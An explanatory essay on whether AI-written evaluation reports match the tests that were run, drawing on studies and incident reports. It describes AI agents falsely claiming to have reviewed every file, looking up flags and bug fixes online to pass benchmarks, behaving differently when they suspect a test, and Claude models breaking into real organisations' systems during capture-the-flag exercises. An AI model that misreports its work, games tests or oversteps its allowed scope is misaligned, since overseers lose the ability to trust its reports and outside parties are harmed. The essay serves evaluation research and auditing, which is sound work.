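# Whether automated evaluation reports reflect the tests that were run

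## What an automated evaluation report claims, and how it is made

In an automated evaluation report, an AI system or a software pipeline writes all or most of the account of a test's method and results. The system under test is usually an AI system too: a language model, an agent (a model that can call software tools and act over many steps) or a finished product such as a chatbot. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, observe that organisations use evaluation results to approve a deployment, roll one back or give an agent more autonomy, and conclude that the results must be open to audit.

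People used to do most of the work of testing a model's behaviour by hand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists the usual steps: researchers build an environment, run the model in it, read the transcripts and aggregate the results. Language models can now do each of these steps and write the report. Many readers never open the code or the logs, so they know the tests only through the report.

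### From a question to a report

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support chatbot that can look up orders in the shop's database. The manager wants to know whether the chatbot leaks private records. She asks a testing agent to check, and the next morning she has a four-page report with the conclusion "no leaks".

A program can't yet answer her question, because "leak" has no fixed meaning. The agent therefore proposes a pass criterion: the assistant fails a conversation if any message it sends contains the name, address or order of a customer other than the one who has proved their identity. A person should approve this wording, because it determines what counts as a leak. For example, the criterion misses a message confirming that somebody is a customer, which is arguably a leak too. Anthropic's practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that two experts in the field should independently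 reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes.

The agent next writes the test conditions in a configuration file: the assistant's version, instructions, tools, data and permissions. It later copies them into the report as the declared conditions. In this example, they include a working lookup tool and a copy of the database with 500 fictitious customers. The effective conditions are those that actually hold during the test, and they are not guaranteed to match the declared ones. Small differences matter because, as El Filali and Bedar stress, prompt formats, model settings and the execution context are part of what an evaluation measures.

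Software then takes over, and no person needs to be present. The harness is the program that gives the system under test its tasks and tools, runs it and records what it does. (Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" only for the machinery that runs and grades the test, and "agent harness" for the software that lets a model act.) The testing agent writes 200 opening messages, including one from a husband who wants his wife's delivery date and one from a caller who claims to work for the courier. A second language model plays the customer for the rest of each conversation. The harness runs each opening three times, because a language model's answers vary between attempts, for a total of 600 runs.

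For each run, the harness saves a transcript, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The raw artifacts include these transcripts and the code, configuration files, outputs and scores. The agent writes the report from the raw artifacts, and anyone checking the report would need them too.

Six hundred transcripts are more than the manager will read, so grading is also automated. A script searches the assistant's messages for the 500 customers' names and addresses. This is fast and repeatable, but it misses paraphrased addresses such as "the blue house opposite the station". For those cases the agent calls an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, transcripts or reports. A judge can recognize paraphrases, but El Filali and Bedar warn that its verdicts inherit the biases and failure modes of the underlying model. A judge can also decline to answer. *Improving Evaluation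 Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two models to rate 893 audit transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined 126, mostly on weapons and cyber topics, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. The paper discloses this, uses a single score where only one judge answered, and drops the transcripts that neither judge scored. In the shop's test, a script that counts only "leak" verdicts would record every refusal to judge as "no leak". Anthropic recommends frequently calibrating model graders against human experts.

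Last, the agent writes the report, which has a summary, a method section, a table of results by type of request, a statistical upper limit on the leak rate and a paragraph of limitations. The manager may approve it without seeing anything else.

### Three questions about "no leaks"

The conclusion can fail at different points between the assistant's behaviour and the manager's desk, and it helps to ask about each separately:

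1. Does the report match the record?
2. Does the record match what happened?
3. Does what happened bear on the claim?

The agent might plan 600 runs, exhaust its budget after 410, and still write the method section from its plan. The report would then claim 600 runs. This is an overclaim, a statement that work was done when the agent's own record shows otherwise. The report would be wrong even if the assistant being tested behaved impeccably in all 410 conversations. Anyone with the transcripts could find the error by counting them.

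Counting the runs correctly does not help if the record omits part of what happened. Suppose all 600 runs take place and the agent counts them correctly, but the harness stores only the first 500 characters of each message. In one run the assistant apologises at length and then, around character 700, prints a stranger's address. The report accurately describes the stored transcripts, but none of them shows the leak. Shortened records are common in practice. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditors, the tool that prints transcripts for the auditor cuts each block of reasoning, answer or tool call at 600 characters.

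A complete transcript can also mislead if it records only what the system said and the test is about what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". The agent succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the shop's assistant might politely refuse in the chat but quote the other customer's order in full in a follow-up email, which the harness does not capture.

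A report can match the record, and the record can match the events, even when the test itself is broken. Suppose the password for the assistant's lookup tool has expired, so every database search returns an error and the assistant tells 600 inquirers that it cannot find the order. The transcripts correctly show zero leaks, but the assistant never held a private record, so its discretion went untested. El Filali and Bedar point out that a failed test may reflect a broken harness rather than a lack of ability. A passed test may also reflect a broken harness, and it is less likely to attract attention. When a model scores zero on a test of skill across many attempts, the engineers at Anthropic suspect the task before they suspect the model. In a leak test, zero is the result everybody hoped for, so nobody has a reason to investigate it unless the test includes a positive control, such as a version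 of the assistant instructed to hand out records freely.

Even when an evaluation tool works, a model's behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Anthropic notes that if a model is aware of the test, researchers can no longer see how it behaves in general. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

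These problems have to be found in different ways. An investigator can find the 190 missing runs from the transcripts alone, but needs evidence from outside the record, such as the mail server's log, to find the truncated address or the indiscreet email. The expired password appears in the transcripts, but a reader will notice it only by asking what the assistant would have needed in order to fail.

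### Where AI systems already do this work

The shop is fictitious, but the practice is real, and its most complete versions come from research automation. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists seven "AI scientist" systems. Three of them (two versions of The AI Scientist, and Agent Laboratory) can form a hypothesis, run the experiments and write the paper without human help. Papers from systems on the list, with varying amounts of human involvement, passed peer review at ICLR 2025 workshops and the ACL 2025 main conference, two established venues in the field.

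Developers also use AI systems to audit how new models behave. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool from October 2025, works much like the shop's test. An auditor model holds conversations with the target, inventing the users and the tool results, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The tool then summarises the target's behaviour, and a researcher can test a hypothesis with minutes of hands-on work. The documentation of the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

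The public may get only one sentence from such an audit. In the summary of its release document for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that on the automated audit the model was less likely than previous models to "falsely claim to have completed tasks". That claim rests on a chain of scenarios, simulated tools, transcripts and judge scores, and each of the three questions applies to that chain.

The method has spread beyond the large developers. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of an assistant named Ash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played vulnerable users in 90 conversations, three for each of 30 combinations of psychiatric profile and conversational intent, and two judge models scored the transcripts. The researchers noticed that a content filter was cutting off one judge's replies when they reached it through an intermediary service, so they switched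 to a direct connection and reported the problem. An unmonitored pipeline might have used the truncated replies for scoring.

People still take part in evaluations at the largest companies. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review, and that Google DeepMind combines them with manual attempts to break its models. It also reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models.

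In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and automated most of a research programme. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, among them sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and deception, and picked public benchmarks to measure each. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the rest, with five working on a problem at once. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a "mini-paper". A monitor, also a language model, compared that description with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially. If the method passed, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator, which returned the scores. The agents produced 1,601 methods. A later check of their logs flagged 39 for cheating, and in 26 of those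 an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported as their best.

The study's design is careful, but public accounts of it differ in how strongly they state the results. According to the paper, the best methods "largely" preserve the models' general capability. The qualifier is needed because the check disqualifies a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's on one of three capability benchmarks, so a small loss can pass. Anthropic's announcement uses the phrase "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. A blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized"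 failures.

### Why polish is weak evidence

Readers have long taken a well-made report as a modest sign of good work. This was reasonable when a polished report took a lot of effort to produce, because a person who had computed confidence intervals and written a thoughtful page on limitations had usually spent time with some data.

A language model can write the standard parts of a paper for almost no money, whether or not the work took place. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Agents wrote each mini-paper's title, abstract, motivation, discussion of related work with at least five references, training objective, description of the data and compliance declarations before training anything. The researchers froze this text so that no agent could adjust its story to the results, which is a legitimate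 practice and a form of preregistration. But it also shows that nearly everything that makes a paper look like a paper can exist before there is any result to report.

The point can be put in terms of probability. A feature of a report is evidence of real work only so far as it is likelier to appear after real work than without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the work was sound, once a reader has seen the feature, are

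odds before × P(feature | sound work) / P(feature | unsound work).

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a model includes a limitations section in 98% of its reports on sound tests and 97% of its reports on unsound ones. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.01, so a reader who finds the section learns almost nothing about whether the test was sound. A missing feature can be more informative, because nobody can check a report that omits the model version or the number of runs.

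A report's statistics can also look the same whether or not the test was sound. The upper limit in the shop's report is the leak rate *p* that would give a 5% chance of no leaks in 600 independent runs. Solving (1 − *p*)^600 = 0.05 gives about 0.5%. Besides the confidence level, the calculation uses only the number of leaks and the number of runs, so the agent would print the same limit after a sound test, after a test with a broken lookup tool, or after 410 runs that it had written up as 600.

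A limitations section does not fill the gap either. A model can always add that the customers were simulated and that results may not generalise, which is true of nearly every such test. The manager needed to know that the database was unreachable, but the report includes this only if the agent noticed it and chose to mention it. Luo and colleagues found similar omissions in two AI scientist systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. Both occasionally made up datasets, or used only part of those they were given, and left this out of the finished papers.

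Evidence that is easy to supply after a real test but hard to supply without one would be more persuasive than any of this. In the shop's case, it might be a transcript that the harness saved where the testing agent cannot edit it. The transcript would show the lookup tool returning a stranger's address and the assistant not disclosing it.

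## When the test run is not the test described

The shop's report takes its declared conditions from a configuration file, which records only how the test was meant to run. The file would be the same if the lookup tool's password expired at midnight, or if the harness skipped a setting it did not recognise. To know the actual conditions, somebody has to measure them while the test runs, or program the harness to do so.

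A test run is valid if the system under test met the condition that the test's designers wanted to impose. Researchers have documented several ways that runs have failed to do this. Some caught the error before publishing, while others found errors that had stood for months.

### A condition that nobody applied

In AI Village, a public project on the website AI Digest, AI agents with their own computers, internet access and a group chat work towards a shared goal. One goal gave them two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* summarises what they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which comes with a warning about possible inaccuracies. The agents set out to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They planned a 3×3×2 design with five scenarios for each of its 18 conditions,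 making 90 versions of the material. A power calculation, which estimates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect, gave a figure of 126.

The agents recruited 39 participants. The survey asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which the agents meant to use to assign people to conditions, but none of them built the assignment step. Claude Opus 4.1 discovered this near the end, when the data it exported contained no conditions. Without groups to compare, the agents could not run the planned analysis. Even a working assignment would have put only about two people in each condition.

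Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, the project's own account, confirms the 39 participants and the missing condition. The 126 belonged to an early plan that promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents could provide. The project's staff asked them to reconsider, and while scaling the plan down the agents merged the recruitment form with the experiment. They had run a pilot in which Opus 4.1 and two other agents filled in the survey. Opus concluded that the sample was biased, because everybody in it was young and preferred not to state a gender, but did not notice that nobody had been assigned a condition.

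The agents' final report admitted the error, so it misled nobody. But they also had a power calculation, design documents and a list of conditions, and an agent working from those could have described an 18-condition experiment on 39 people with every number correct. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well be better at running surveys, but Tekofsky points out that students often make similar mistakes in their first experiments.

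### A model that never ran

In the AI Village case, people at least answered the survey, but an evaluation can produce a score even when the model received no input.

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, set out to measure how often small language models, of the kind that run on a laptop, produce a valid tool call. A tool call is a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, and a coding agent can't act without one. Between the harness and the model sits a serving program, which loads the model, passes it the prompt and returns its output. Tang and Zheng mainly used one called Ollama. With two families of models, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, the following happened:

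1. The harness sent Ollama the task and, in a separate field of the request, a list of the available tools.
2. Ollama checked a fixed flag in the model's template. The flag marked the model as unable to use tools, so Ollama rejected the request with an error code (HTTP 400) and the message "does not support tools". The model received nothing.
3. The harness tried again, gave up, and saved a generic error sentence in the place where the model's reply would normally go. It did not save the error code.
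4. A script that reads only the saved replies would find an ordinary message with no tool call in it, and would count a turn in which the model chose not to call a tool.
5. After doing this for every turn, the script would report a success rate of 0%.

Tang and Zheng avoided the last two steps by searching the replies for the harness's exact error sentence. They divided the number of valid calls by the number of turns the model actually produced. The rejected models produced no turns across eight attempts at the task, so their rate is 0/0, which is undefined. The naive script includes the error messages in the denominator, so it gives a rate of zero.

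When they described the tools in the text of the prompt instead, and left the separate field empty, the same models ran:

| Model | Naive score, default request | Requests that Ollama rejected | Score with tools described in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | all | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0% | all | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270m | 0% | all | 38% |

These scores are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 75% for each score of 38%. Gemma-3-4B's 100% also needs careful reading, because the formula leaves out the turns in which the model did not respond, about half of its total. Tang and Zheng therefore recommend printing the share of non-responses next to the score.

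The rejection was a policy of the serving program. The same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) ran without trouble under a second program, llama.cpp. A third, vLLM, rejected the request for both models tested until two settings were switched on, and a fourth, SGLang, accepted the request but returned any tool call as plain text. A report that lists only "Phi-3, with tools" therefore omits the serving program and its settings, which can decide the result.

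Even for models that Ollama accepted, scores depended heavily on how the tools were presented, and no single setting was fair to every model. Adding a written tool list and a call format to the default request raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 23% to 82%. The same addition raised Llama-3.2-3B from 60% to 82%, but its score fell to 44% when the tools appeared only in the text, because it has built-in support for the separate tools field.

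The study is small and covers one version of Ollama and one harness. Tang and Zheng say some benchmarks already record such errors separately. But the rejections recurred on two further tasks, as one would expect of a check that runs before the model receives the prompt.

Like the shop's expired password, this fault would look like success in a safety test, because a model that receives no request can't leak an address or agree to help with a crime. The report's writer has to count such runs separately before claiming that the model passed.

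### Tools that return wrong data without an error

The expired password in the shop's test at least left error messages in the transcripts. Some faulty tools instead return an empty list and a success code, so the transcript looks just like one for a customer who has never ordered anything.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) measured how easily this happens with real data sources. They sent slightly wrong requests, of the kinds an agent might make, to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another). Eleven of the 15 failed silently at least once. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in one case was 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Of the 14 that they could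 test with oversized requests, six returned fewer records than requested and gave no error.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, studied the same problem in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects AI agents to scientific databases. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases covering 15 databases. This 46% rate is not an estimate of how often the tools fail, because the test cases came from a list of likely failures that a language model had compiled from the documentation. They traced 52 of the 91 failures to the API and 25 to the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. For example, the antimicrobial-peptide database AMPSphere shows predicted activity on its website but omits it from its API, so an agent's query returns no sign that a prediction exists. They also noticed that the agent generally disclosed obvious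 failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not disclose that a result might be incomplete.

Dip and colleagues tested whether capable agents notice when a number looks wrong. The agents had to count the records in a 400-record catalogue that matched two or three conditions. When the catalogue worked properly, seven openly available models gave the right count 84.9% of the time on average. When the researchers planted a silent fault, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. The 74.0% figure does not measure how often such faults occur.

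The fault can be detected, but only by asking the API further questions. Suppose an agent wants the number of human liver samples. On any API that applies its filters correctly,

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human).

A tester can run this check without knowing the right answer. If the catalogue has 150 human samples and 40 of them are from the liver, the first two queries should return 40 and 110, which add up to 150. If the API ignores the second condition, each query returns 150 and the sum is 300.

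Warning the agents about the failed check helped surprisingly little, leaving 70.1% of answers wrong. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still gave the number. In an evaluation report, this could put a wrong figure in the results table with a mild caveat below it. Allowing the agents to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the error rate to 18.2%, with large differences between models. SilentGuard, a harness that withholds any number that fails the check, was the most reliable remedy. It cut wrong answers to 1.7%, and on three versions of the more advanced GPT-5.6 it cut them from 70.2% to 0.5%.

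SilentGuard reduces wrong answers mostly by declining to answer, and it can't detect a fault that leaves the equation true. When the researchers altered one filter name in the documentation for nine real APIs, SilentGuard cut the share of wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. For an evaluation, a missing number is better than a wrong one because the reader can see that something went wrong.

### An internet connection that nobody knew about

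In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

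The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a private network and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Claude's prompts stated that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But an outside company, Irregular, had supplied some of the environments, and a misconfiguration had left the machines in them connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection.

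The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, though the connection was not open in all of them. It found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the prompts had been wrong for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

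In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website, and attacked it in four separate runs. In another exercise, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others on the internet, and broke into one of them. Any score from such a run measures performance on a different exercise from the one in the report. The discrepancy was visible in the transcripts of all four Opus 4.7 runs, where the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real. Nobody had compared that statement with the prompt.

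The July review was incomplete. Anthropic said in September that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and that they had missed a set of runs with internet access. Its staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. METR has agreed to investigate independently, and Irregular told Axios at the end of July that its own investigation was still going on (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

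Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that, besides the faults in Irregular's environments, monitors found misconfigured sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in the company's internal evaluations. Models had made use of them but did not compromise any outside system. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases in which Claude had acted on live websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Anthropic considers the harm in these cases minimal and has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

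### Agents that look up the answer

Sometimes the evaluators know the agent has internet access but don't anticipate how it will use it. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reviewed its old evaluation logs with a tool that uses language models to read transcripts. Reviewers confirmed by hand each case of successful cheating that it reported.

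One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. Competitors often post write-ups of their solutions online afterwards. GPT-5 downloaded one, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found. CAISI counted three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models it checked. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair old bugs in open-source software, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. On two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to download a newer version of the software and read the existing fix.

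In these runs the task changed from solving a problem to finding its solution, and the score could not show the change because a successful search and a successful attack both produce the correct flag. A similar problem can arise without internet access if the grading program accepts the wrong kind of success. In one test, GPT-4o had to use a specific software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader gave it credit.

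The counts are low, and CAISI says successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, though no guess succeeded. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases, and the models are now at least about a year old. Only two of the more capable models managed to look up flags, one in three cases and the other in one, which is too few to show whether the problem grows with ability. Still, on a 40-task benchmark that a model attempts once, each flag it looks up adds 2.5 percentage points to its score.

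It is debatable whether all of this was cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench instructions had never forbidden models to look up solutions. The agents broke no written rule, but the score would still mislead a reader who took it as a measure of hacking skill. Under its rewritten rules, CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites, because hackers legitimately consult documentation.

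CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation was unclear about which was right. Two evaluators could therefore each accurately report a score on "SWE-bench Verified" after running tests with different rules.

### Models that recognise the test

Whether a model believes it is being tested can change its behaviour even when every declared setting is correct, and no configuration file records this.

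After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry during an exercise, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In every harmful run by the newer models, the model had first stated that its environment was simulated.

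They were right, and this makes the 30% hard to interpret. The rate on a live network would be lower if the models acted only because they thought nothing real was at stake, but it might not be if they would have found some other justification. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result generalises. All of the harmful runs included such a statement, but this does not show how often models recognise tests in general, because it covers only runs that ended in harm, in a scenario full of clues.

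What a model says about its surroundings is an imperfect measure of what it believes. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it was on the real internet. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from points within that transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single tool results to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed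 based on what Claude wrote.

Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. Upstox, a broker that publishes news, reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations once it suspected a test. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems. A model may behave better than usual if it infers that examiners are watching, or worse if it infers that the victims are fictional, so a reader can't correct for the error by simply assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the report says.

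### Measuring the conditions during the run

A harness can measure most of a model's surroundings, though not what the model believes about them. The easiest check is a count. In the AI Village experiment, a table of participants per condition would have been empty after the first few responses, when the agents could still have repaired the form.

The harness should also record which model replied, because a configuration file names only the model that the testing agent requested. Many servers return an identifier with each reply. The harness should log it every time, because a label such as "llama3.2:latest", used for one model in Tang and Zheng's study, can point to different weights after an update. The model's name alone is not enough. Tang and Zheng also recommend reporting the serving program, its version and the component that extracts tool calls, and logging every rejected request,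 timeout or empty response as a separate outcome. The identifier shows only what the server's operator chose to return, so it would reveal a wrong setting but not whether a provider had changed the model and kept the name.

To check a tool, the harness needs a question with a known answer. In the shop's test, it could look up a fictitious customer in the database before each batch of conversations and confirm that the tool returns the exact address stored there. It could then look up a customer who is not in the database and confirm that the tool returns nothing. It should repeat both checks during the night, because a password that works for the first run may expire before the three-hundredth. Where nobody knows the right answer, Dip and colleagues suggest changing the value of a filter and seeing whether the count changes. This caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that their APIs had ignored.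 When a check fails, the harness should stop the run or mark it invalid. The experiments with warnings show why the agent should not make that decision.

A network test needs two connection attempts from inside the environment. The harness tries to reach an outside address known to be working, which should fail, and then the intended target, which should succeed. The second attempt matters because in two of the July incidents the models looked elsewhere after failing to reach their targets. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge has a solution, and monitor network activity throughout. One failed connection shows only that one route is closed, so testers should also have the model look for a way out before the evaluation, under close supervision.

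Anthropic has also changed its advice on prompts and now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording is an instruction, so it remains correct even if somebody has misconfigured the network. The claim that the model had no internet access was false in the Irregular environments.

The report can then show the measured conditions beside the declared ones. For a test like Irregular's, it might state that the test was declared to have no internet access, but that an outside address responded at 03:12.

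## When the report departs from the run's own record

The agent can write a report that contradicts the harness's record, even when the harness measures every condition correctly and keeps every transcript. The shop's report, for example, gave the number of runs as 600 when there had been 410. Establishing such an error doesn't require judging whether the test was well designed or what the agent intended.

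Overclaims of this kind are one of three main ways reports depart from the record. An agent can also misattribute a number, reporting a real figure under the wrong run, metric or system, or it can invent a result that no run produced. Researchers have recently looked for all three, and invention seems to be by far the rarest in the most capable models.

### Agents that claim to have read everything

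*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of tests in which an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519). The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, or a backup job that reports success when it fails.

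The tasks were long but feasible. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files. They checked that each collection fitted within every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The largest collection filled 76% of the smallest window. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four openly available models ran in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

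To find out what an agent had read, the researchers relied on the transcript:

1. Before the runs, they listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file of the collection.
2. During each run, the harness recorded every tool result, including those of subagents (helper agents to which the main agent hands part of the work).
3. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result. Listing the file's name or compiling it did not count.
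4. If the agent had touched every file, the run counted as complete. Otherwise an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, admitted the gap or left it unmentioned.

In 774 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file unread. In 622 of those, or 80.4%, the report was misleading.

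| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Every model wrote misleading reports for more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5's reports always either disclosed that the run was incomplete or made a false claim, while Grok-4.6's mostly didn't mention it.

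Some reports falsely claimed that the model had read everything. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service but wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". The one defect it missed was in a file it had not opened. Omissions were less obvious. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never read 85 of them.

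Sorting the reports requires judgement, unlike measuring coverage, so Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify each incomplete run eight times. It gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs. Most of its disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or merely kept quiet, and the total share of misleading reports hardly changed. Repetition can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, but the quoted examples are clear enough for readers to check without the judge.

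### Whether a reviewer has to open every file

An experienced auditor might skip a folder of machine-generated tables, or search it only for one dangerous pattern, so an unread file doesn't prove that the auditor did bad work.

The study's design allows this. A file counted as touched if a search returned a single unique line from it, and an agent could not fail for reading only part of a file it had opened. The prompts also asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, so an agent could skip anything as long as it said so. In one run, Opus 5 named the 74 proofs it had read line by line and described 113 unread ones as the main gap in its report.

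The objection weakens the 67.9% figure, which measures unread files, not poor reviewing. It also applies to some extent to the silent cases. When Gemini 3.1 Pro planned the software team's work, it reported filtering the backlog for fixed dates and urgent items, as many managers would. But it also wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets", although it had opened only 24 of the 519 files. The objection doesn't apply to the 409 false claims, because an agent that decides to sample has no reason to say that it read everything.

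If anything, the lenient criterion misses some overclaims. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one such run, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs, although it had received only 57% of the lines.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the false claim itself did not cause the misses. It does stop the reader from looking at the files that the agent skipped.

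Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, at 76.8%. Many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were unusually hard to spot, so the figure is weak evidence about honest agents in general. The ratio of 1.8 also mixes easy and hard tasks, so it is better treated as a rough indication than as the effect of overclaiming. Admitting a gap is still useful, because a reader who knows that 113 proofs are unread can send them to someone else.

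A model can also read a file without checking its contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to approve or reject the proof. In the runs where it approved, it had restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also wrote that it had checked the proof line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Those runs would still count as complete if judged by the number of files opened.

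The percentages don't carry over to all agent work. The researchers adjusted the tasks, mostly against Claude Opus, until they were demanding enough to produce the behaviour reliably, which simpler collections did not. But an agent reporting on several hundred transcripts faces much the same job as these agents did, with many long files and a reader who is unlikely to open them. If the shop's agent writes that it reviewed all 600 conversations, the manager has reason to check which ones it opened.

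### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can do all the work it reports and still misattribute the results. Agent-written research papers are a good place to look for this error because they contain hundreds of figures and the agents' files are sometimes public.

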